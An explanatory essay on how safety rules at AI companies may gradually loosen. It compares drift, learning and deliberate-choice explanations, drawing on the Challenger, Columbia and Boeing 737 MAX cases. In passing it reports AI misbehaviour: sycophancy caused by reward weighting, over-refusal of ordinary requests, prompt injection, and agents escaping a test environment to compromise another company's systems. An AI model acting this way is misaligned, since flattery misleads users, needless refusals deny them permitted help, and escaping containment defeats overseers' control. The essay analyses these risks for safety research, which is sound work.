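# The gradual erosion of safety norms in companies that keep updating AI products

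## How an AI product's safety rules can loosen, and three explanations of why

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a commercial product built on a language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. The company that sells it keeps changing it after release. Engineers retrain the model, policy staff rewrite the rules on what it may say, and product teams adjust the filters around it. OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

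Any such change can tighten or loosen the product's guardrails, the measures that limit what it will do (trained refusals, filters, instructions and account rules). A company could lose a safety standard through many small loosenings, each of which looked reasonable to the people who approved it. Sociologists call this process the normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

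It is hard to establish whether safety norms are eroding at AI companies, because a loosened rule looks much the same to users whatever caused it. Suppose a chatbot that used to refuse questions about the maximum dose of a painkiller begins to answer them. The staff may have forgotten why the rule existed. They may have found that the refusals sent worried parents to worse sources and stopped nobody with bad intentions. Or they may expect a few people to come to harm and accept that because a rival's chatbot already answers such questions.

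### From training to release

According to OpenAI, an update to one of its models starts with post-training, the stage that turns a raw text-predicting model into an assistant. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of good replies, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which may separately measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

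The result depends on each signal's weight relative to the others, so a safety standard can weaken even if no one changes the safety signal itself. For example, if a safety signal has 40 of 100 points and engineers add a 25-point signal for replies that users like, the safety signal's share falls from 40% to 32% (40/125). OpenAI believes something like this happened in the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

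Teams work on many small adjustments in parallel, test each one separately and then combine them into a single candidate model. They run the candidate through offline tests, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also spend time talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Only some of the safety tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a version must pass them before release. In spring 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to record progress. The most capable models are also checked for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and undergo red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares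 their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one. If the results are good and managers approve, the company can release the new version to everybody in as little as two days.

Companies can change some guardrails without retraining the model. One is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. When the April 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the old model, which began on Monday, took about 24 hours. A quick prompt edit can loosen a rule as easily as tighten one. Filters are separate programs that screen prompts and replies, and an engineer can loosen the product without changing the model by raising the score at which a filter blocks a message.

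Tests can also become outdated as people use a product differently. OpenAI admitted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before, and that it had no launch test for flattery. Its existing tests therefore covered less of what users were doing. A/B tests have a different weakness, because they compare each update only with the version just before it. If staff worry only about a fall of two points or more on some safety measure, ten updates that each lower it by one point will all pass, for a total fall of ten points.

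Another explanation is that safety staff have too little time and authority. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that shorter development cycles leave less time for safety checks, and that ethics teams may be able to advise on a launch but not stop it. The study relies on company documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes. It describes a plausible mechanism but cannot show how often that mechanism determines launch decisions.

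### What counts as a loosening

Frimpong argues more broadly that a review process can formally continue after it has lost its influence, and a similar gap can open between a company's written rules and its product's behaviour. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery throughout April 2025, but ChatGPT's behaviour changed anyway. Written commitments can also weaken while internal practice stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) studies safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies state which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. It allows that some weakened commitments may be changes only in what a company discloses. A history of a company's documents and a history of test results on its product are therefore separate evidence, and neither can replace the other.

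A model can also refuse less often because its developer has reduced over-refusal, without loosening its safety rules. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). In one case from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several collections of these prompts, including XSTest and the larger OR-Bench, and notes that safety training can cause a model to reject safe prompts.

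A company may be able to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of innocent questions, without giving up any safety. In the audit, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% depending on the model, while several models almost never complied with harmful requests. Across all 21 models, the two rates had practically no correlation (r = −0.032, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Models that refused many innocent questions were no more likely than others to refuse dangerous ones.

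That figure compares different models, though. When a company updates a single model, the goals of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can conflict. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared training methods on 500 ordinary requests and a standard set of harmful ones. SafeChain reduced refusals of ordinary requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. Models trained with R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method balanced the two goals better, though some over-refusal remained. Outsiders can therefore check a company's claim that it has only repaired over-refusal, provided they can test the old and new versions on both kinds of prompt.

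### Drift, learning and deliberate choice

The drift explanation holds that a rule can loosen without anyone wanting it to. Staff compare each version with the last one they accepted, and because that one caused no visible disaster, a little more deviation seems fine. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies. In this account, staff are competent and believe that the product is safe. They work under production pressure, meaning that schedules, rivals and the need for revenue discourage safety work that takes time and adds friction, but they do not think of themselves as trading safety away.

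Those who describe this loosening as learning argue that nobody can write good safety rules entirely in advance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the fullest case for this view. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump, so it made sense to treat even weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If progress is continuous, the current system resembles the next one, and what its users reveal about its dangers will still apply. Releasing systems is then a way to learn about safety, and it is best to do so early, when mistakes do little harm. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

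Some evidence suggests that real use teaches companies things that research misses. After two years of offering developers access to GPT-3 and later models, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it had found limitations in existing tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same argument at the TED conference in April 2025. He said that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" (transcript in The Singju Post, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power*, 2025). On this view, some early rules will prove too strict, and dropping them is a sign that the process works.

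Altman had also pointed to OpenAI's safety record, with roughly a tenth of the world using its systems. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, replied that a track record is irrelevant when the power of the technology grows exponentially. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that one model may differ so much from the last that the old precautions stop working, and that a company that waits until it can observe impacts will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it says it may restrict a model to controlled settings or trusted users where risks become unacceptable. The two sides disagree about how closely each new model resembles the one before. In any case, the premise that the stakes are low can hold only temporarily. In the same interview,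 Altman described AI agents, which act on a user's computer and accounts, as the most consequential safety challenge the company had yet faced.

The third explanation is that somebody knew the risk and took it. Its classic form is the "amoral calculator" model of corporate crime, which Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) traces to Kagan and Scholz (1984). In this model, managers break a rule whenever the gain, B, is greater than the expected penalty, p × F, where F is the penalty and p is the chance of incurring it. Vaughan at first thought the Challenger disaster was such a case, but NASA's own documents changed her mind, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

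Some companies have behaved this way. Executives in the American heavy electrical equipment industry admitted that they had known their price fixing was illegal. Ford documents on the Pinto car compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the deaths it would prevent. But Vaughan found the wider evidence thin. Researchers seldom see managers make such decisions, and the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of the 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that he examined. The model also needs some adjustment for AI, because many of the rules at issue are a company's own and relaxing them carries no legal penalty, so F may be little more than bad press.

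A conscientious manager could also choose to loosen a safety rule. If a safeguard drives users to rivals that lack it, the firm loses ground and the world is hardly safer. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, was more pessimistic and expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". This was a forecast, and the study documents no such decision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has acknowledged the competitive pressure, warning of "race conditions", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In the same article, Max Tegmark, founder of the campaigning Future of Life Institute, charged that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

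In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, and it came close to naming competition as the reason. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But competition does not always lead a company to loosen its rules. At about the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude in response. Axios reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, and that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

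### Telling the explanations apart

An investigator with full access to a company would expect to find different things under each explanation.

| | Who knew that the risk had grown | Reason on record at the time | When the rule loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Nobody who made the decision, though specialists may have had doubts | Earlier versions caused no disaster | Gradually, after uneventful releases, and faster under production pressure |
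| Learning | The decision-makers looked, and judged the risk smaller than they had feared or worth the benefit | New data, such as misuse reports, test results or counts of over-refusal | Soon after the data arrive |
| Deliberate choice | The decision-makers, who accepted it | Rivals, revenue or political demands, at least in private | Around rivals' launches, large contracts or government pressure |

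Learning should also run in both directions. If release teaches a company where the dangers lie, some of its rules ought to get stricter.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on the dates of policy changes, which outsiders can see even though they seldom see internal memos. A researcher would date every revision of a company's published policies, mark each as tighter or looser, and check what came before the looser ones. Loosening after new safety information, such as incidents and findings, would suggest learning, while loosening after moves by rivals would suggest normalisation. The two explanations also predict different changes in wording. Under normalisation, procedural language should grow more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors should become entrenched. Under learning, companies should qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds, the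 levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply.

That last prediction understates what learning can explain, since a company may also discover that it set a threshold too low, and raising it will look like a weakening. A bigger problem with the timing test is that deliberate choice also follows competitive events, probably more closely than drift does, because habits relax slowly while an executive who decides to match a rival can act within weeks. Dates can therefore provide evidence for or against learning, but they cannot distinguish drift from choice. A researcher would need evidence of who knew what, from internal messages, testimony or staff warnings, to do that. Dates are also harder to interpret when a new model launches, because the launch brings new test results and a new competitive position in the same week. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that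 the difficulty of distinguishing adaptation from weakening may matter most around such high-stakes releases.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the changelogs and announcements that came with them. Under the paper's strict standard, these accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. This difference fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. In decoupling, an organisation displays a formal structure that differs from what it does, which would make weakenings harder to see than improvements. In structural secrecy, division of labour keeps information from people who need it without anyone hiding it. That would leave gaps in the accounts, but it gives no reason for the gaps to favour one direction. Zhu does not infer a motive, because the people who write changelogs may simply be keen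 on the new measures.

Even with good records, some episodes fit more than one explanation. Altman told his TED audience that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on offensive images because users wanted more freedom and the company "couldn't point to real world harm". Taken at face value, this is learning, because the company corrected a rule in response to evidence. Someone who has studied the Challenger disaster would be uneasy about assuming that no visible harm means no danger. A more permissive image tool is also more attractive to users, and OpenAI was competing for them. Barkett and colleagues grant that public resignations by safety researchers are likewise consistent with both normalisation and learning under difficult conditions.

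Anthropic's 2026 policy change came with two defences. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argued that the strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake. He had pushed for the change inside the company, and had not worked there when it made the original commitments. The company also argued that keeping to its old principle while rivals pressed on would not make the world safer. Both reasons may be sincere, but the second is hard to classify using the timing test. Anthropic had arguably learned something about its rivals, and whether the revision then counts as learning depends on whether a fact about competitors is also information about safety.

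## Theories of organisational drift and the accidents behind them

The theory of drift comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging these seals but kept flying the shuttle. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) set out to explain how competent engineers came to regard the damage as normal.

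### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster consisted of stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either. But according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a test in 1977 showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the gap would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

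The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary O-ring that gas had eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). The next flight showed no damage. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let gas through in a narrow jet. It calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and found in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. When two more joints showed erosion in February 1984, these figures were used to set a limit on acceptable damage and to justify further flights. The designers had never expected any erosion, and the margin was only 0.005 inches, but senior NASA managers approved the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

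One of the safety checks made the problem worse. Before each launch, technicians forced air into the joints to make sure the rings sealed, and over time NASA raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty. As the pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Managers at both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain each joint passed its test.

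In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past primary rings, and for the first time heat reached a secondary one. Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might behave the same way and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas eroded 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, which had assumed that the ring would seal first. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until engineers had solved the problem or could show why it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, reasoning that the earlier, weaker leak check had missed a bad ring and the stronger one would catch it.

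Vaughan found the same cycle in each of these episodes. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, recorded it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with the damage accepted in the previous one, so the standard moved a long way between 1977 and 1986, though nobody proposed so large a change.

The signs of danger were also much less clear at the time than they look when listed afterwards. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan sorts them into three kinds. Mixed signals were bad flights followed by good ones, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the fault. Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. The cold of January 1985 seems to fit, since Thiokol called it the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Routine signals were so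 frequent that engineers took them as the machine working as predicted. All four flights after the cold one had some joint damage.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was well below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His evidence was weak. The coldest flight had leaked the most soot, but a flight at 75°F had leaked some too, and when NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger, he could not.

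According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

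Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly described the meeting the same way. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, because five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight. When evidence is as thin as Boisjoly's, the outcome depends almost entirely on which side has to prove its case. Under NASA's usual practice, the same few data points would have stopped the launch.

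### Following the rules

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed bad management. In its view, those in charge at Thiokol and Marshall either knew how dangerous the joints were or ought to have found out. Vaughan went through the records of the rule violations, which she called "alleged" in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, and reconstructed how the decisions had looked to the people making them.

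NASA's own procedures required the waivers, for example. Any part that could destroy the shuttle by failing, and that had no dependable backup, needed one before it could fly. Marshall put the booster joint in this category in December 1982, after accepting that the second O-ring might not work once the joint had opened, and the waiver followed in March 1983. Staff who had completed all such steps believed that they had done everything possible for safety. They also grounded the shuttle for faults that they recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, which suggests that managers did not care only about the schedule. Vaughan writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

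The central decisions to live with erosion went through formal reviews, which were open to all and adversarial by design. But some summaries of her book, such as Psych Safety's, go a little too far in saying that nobody broke any rules. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall had not entered the 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system. Marshall also did not tell the next level of management about the 1985 launch constraint, though NASA's rules required it to.

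Those reviews failed because of structural secrecy. Each level of management relied on analysis from the level below, so a mistaken judgement at the bottom gained authority as it moved up. Senior managers had heard about the erosion as early as March 1984, but those who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or its six waivers. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests and were funded by the organisation they were supposed to check. Production pressure also contributed. Vaughan argues that NASA, whose yearly funding partly depended on the schedule, could delay it for an obvious threat but not for a long study of a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

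### Other theories of how safety slips

Before Vaughan, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He described a long incubation period before disasters, in which warnings accumulate while people misread them or each have only one piece of the information. For instance, before a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, other heaps had slipped and residents had complained. Turner thought organisations could prevent such disasters if they recognised the warnings in time.

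The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation for why organisations drift towards accidents. His 1997 diagram shows the possible ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures move the organisation towards accidents, while safety campaigns push back. People notice at once when money runs short or work piles up, but they may discover the limit of safe work only by crossing it. An AI company has much the same problem if it can count departing users every day but seldom hears about the harm a weaker guardrail has done.

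Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, studied a case in which the written rules hardly changed, unlike at NASA, where officials signed off each new level of damage. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributed this to "practical drift". Each unit had gradually adapted its habits to its own daily work while assuming that the others still followed the written procedures. The helicopter crews and the fighter pilots had ended up using different radio frequencies and identification codes, which did no harm until they met.

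Sidney Dekker brought many of these ideas together in *Drift into Failure* (2011). In Barkett and colleagues' summary, he argued that organisations under lasting competitive pressure approach the limit of safe operation in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. He also warned that regulators and other protective bodies can become part of the process.

Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, whatever the standards of the people running them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and contradictory instruments misled the operators. Researchers at Berkeley,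 including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found staff who trained constantly, reported small errors and let the person with the most expertise decide in an emergency.

If Perrow is right, an accident does not show that anyone's standards had slipped. Barkett and colleagues think that the plant at Three Mile Island was too complex for the operators to follow, but that standards had slipped as well. The operators could not treat each minor fault as a crisis, so they had got into the habit of handling such faults informally, without reporting them.

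### Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

After the Challenger accident, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, set up a database of faults, let engineers into the whole launch review and created a new safety office. It still lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch in January, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. Months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

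Vaughan traces how the reforms wore away. The Commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. Instead, each NASA center kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it oversaw. Funding rose at first and then fell. NASA again cut its safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors, and its tracking of faults got worse. Building the International Space Station created new deadlines, and each safe landing made the cuts look more reasonable. Many employees were sure that the agency had changed too much since 1986 for the same thing to happen again.

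The official Columbia report's agreement with Vaughan's theory is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan worked on the inquiry's staff and wrote one of the report's chapters. A count of reported faults, which Sedlar and colleagues take from Dillon and others (2013), provides some separate support. The count fell over successive missions before each disaster, and Dillon's team thought that staff had stopped reporting familiar faults rather than solving them. The reforms may still have done some good. The shuttle flew 87 missions safely between the two accidents, and, as Vaughan concedes, nobody can count the mistakes that the reforms prevented.

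Outside oversight of Boeing had weakened before two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Barkett and colleagues describe how the program had grown. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and it fitted larger engines to an old design so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. MCAS began as a minor feature for rare, steep climbs. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and somebody judged each change acceptable.

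The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, was supposed to check these assessments. In practice, Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently.

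The 737 MAX is a less pure case of drift than the O-rings because it also involved deliberate choices. Avoiding simulator training was a commercial goal from the start. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

### Evidence from other industries

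A theory that fits these famous accidents might not fit ordinary workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers on the normalisation of deviance or of risk. They found 147 and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that dealt only with the space shuttles. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare, nine about energy and processing plants, and the rest about railways, aviation, firefighting and similar work.

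One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven components: risk normalisation, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, the absence of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. In the resulting model, an organisation departs from a procedure, nothing bad happens, people come to see the risk as smaller, and they depart further. For example, train drivers on certain routes pass so many warning signals that driving under a warning has become normal, and some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors early to free the operating room.

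The review found similar components across industries, with some variation. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalisation came up in only three of those, but in eight of the nine papers on energy and processing. The review cannot support the broad claim for which Barkett and colleagues cite it, that these dynamics belong to any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure. Its search selected papers by researchers who already used the concept, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful. Most of the papers analysed no new data, and Sedlar and colleagues did not grade their quality. They call their own model preliminary and untested, and ask for experiments. Psychologists have run several on near misses.

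The review describes a distinction from Heimann (2005) that applies especially well to chatbots, between the error of taking a harmful action and the error of insisting on a needless precaution. A new organisation fears the first kind and sets strict limits. Accidents are then rare, so managers focus on the cost of the precautions and relax them until something goes badly wrong, and the cycle starts again. For a chatbot, the two errors are helping with a harmful request and over-refusal. A company that has had no disaster will see many complaints about refusals and few about harm, even if its limits are already too loose. But the complaints may also be right. Sedlar and colleagues point out that in medicine, withholding a treatment can kill a patient just as giving the wrong one can.

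### Applying the theory to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, believe that theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply this research to the leading AI companies. They look for four mechanisms. One is production pressure, which comes from competition between a handful of companies and between the United States and China. They argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as at NASA, so that people who want to delay a release must justify the delay.

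Past success gives staff false assurance. If a model passes its tests and its release causes no visible harm, they take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, and stricter tests become harder to argue for. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and under different incentives. Red-teamers, like the ethics teams that Frimpong describes, may be unable to delay a launch even when they have documented a serious flaw.

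The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's certification of its own aircraft. But "erosion" may be the wrong word, because the FAA had real powers and gave some of them away, whereas the paper describes oversight of AI as still embryonic. Standards can slip just as easily under a weak regulator, but the problem has a different history and needs a different remedy.

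The paper provides more evidence about the conditions in which drift could occur than about companies' decisions. It establishes that AI companies compete, divide their labour and largely check themselves, but it does not trace a single safety standard through successive releases, the way Vaughan traced the limit on O-ring erosion. Its most dramatic example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped from their test environment and compromised another company's systems. This was a serious safety failure, but an accident alone cannot show that the company had gradually come to accept more risk.

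Barkett and colleagues admit that they can offer no "smoking gun", because drift is invisible to the people involved and the full record becomes available only after a disaster. It is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all, whereas an engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring. AI companies also employ large safety teams and talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organisation's structure stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

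In an essay quoted at length in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model will read. Companies know that models are vulnerable to this, but still sell products that act on a model's output without a person checking it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong. According to Rehberger, vendors then become less careful because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

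His example is in one way worse than the O-rings, because attackers, unlike hot gas, can choose when to strike. They may ignore a product until enough people trust it with their money or their email, so a year without attacks proves very little about its safety. It is also less clearly a case of drift, because vendors who know about a weakness and ship the product anyway may have decided that the sales are worth the risk.

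### Problems with the theory

Hindsight affects all of these accounts. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can pick out every memo about O-rings from thousands about other parts, and together they look like a steady decline. The engineers saw those memos one at a time, among reports of many other faults, several of which seemed more urgent. Vaughan took more trouble than most to reconstruct what people knew at each date, but she still chose which history to study because of how it had ended.

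Nearly all the cases come from disasters, and nobody has counted the organisations that relaxed a standard and came to no harm. If standards had slipped at 90% of the companies that had a major accident and also at 90% of those that did not, knowing that a company's standards had slipped would not help anyone predict an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, a system that mostly gets things right, and Vaughan (2024) describes the resulting book as her "negative case". Her study is a useful comparison, but it does not show how many organisations relaxed a standard without harm.

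Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, questions whether departing from a rule is a bad sign. He argues in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that no procedure fits every situation, so people adjust constantly, and that these adjustments are why work usually goes well. Some of the papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed support him. Workers told researchers that they could not meet their targets if they followed every rule perfectly, and some clinicians departed from procedures to spare patients discomfort. NASA's engineers also thought they were adjusting sensibly, and they were wrong. Hollnagel's argument still means that an observer needs some evidence about the consequences of a change before calling it erosion.

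Drift is particularly difficult to identify in AI because the industry has no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues note that in a young technology, whatever companies currently do becomes the baseline. NASA's shuttle was experimental too, but its designers had at least specified that hot gas should not reach the O-rings. Researchers can instead use a chatbot's earlier rules or test results as a baseline, but if they find a change, they still have to ask whether the old rule protected anybody. Rehberger's example largely avoids this difficulty, since software engineers had learned long before chatbots not to let a program act on unchecked input from strangers.

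## What people infer from a run of successes and from small steps

Staff who trust a product because its earlier versions caused no disaster have some evidence that it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is and how many people used the product.

### What an uneventful trial shows

Suppose a new version of a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each week, and the company tries it on 50,000 users for a week. On average, such a trial would produce half a case. The chance of seeing none is about 61% (0.99999 multiplied by itself 50,000 times), so most such trials would make the version look safe. If the company then released it to 500 million users, it would seriously harm about 5,000 of them every week.

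Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate of a problem could be when a trial finds no cases. If the trial had n users, the rate could be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, a trial would find no cases only about 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 50,000 users, the rate could be as high as about 6 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 cases a week after a full release. The company would need 300,000 users without a case to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000.

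A comparison group does not help much. If the old version harms 1 user in 100,000 and the new one harms 2, and each has 50,000 users, the new version will show no more cases than the old one about 53% of the time. The same trial could usually detect a one-point rise in the percentage of users who return each day, because thousands of people contribute to that figure. A/B tests, including the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, are therefore much better at measuring popularity than rare harm. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the company hears about every case.

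The quiet week is still some evidence that the new version is harmless. Someone who thought the version equally likely to be harmless or to have the 1-in-100,000 fault should now put the chance of the fault at 38% instead of 50%. Five quiet weeks would lower it to 8%, but only if the product stayed the same. A company that updates its model between trials can combine the results only if the versions are alike in the ways that matter, and OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about whether they are.

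### How a moving baseline hides a large change

Small steps can cause trouble even when a company measures the harm directly. In a second invented example, a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 2% of the prompts in a safety test, and each update adds half a percentage point. The company allows a new version to be at most half a point worse than the last. Twelve updates in a row pass, and the rate reaches 8%. With a fixed limit of 3%, the third update would have failed, at 3.5%.

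Measurement error makes the small steps even harder to see. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a rise from 2% to 2.5% means five more unsafe responses, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The team would need about 14,000 prompts for each version to detect the rise four times out of five. Twelve such rises take the rate from 2% to 8%, which means 60 more unsafe responses, a difference that is clear with 1,000 prompts. A team that tests each version only against the previous one could honestly report "no significant change" all twelve times, even though a single comparison with the original would reveal the increase.

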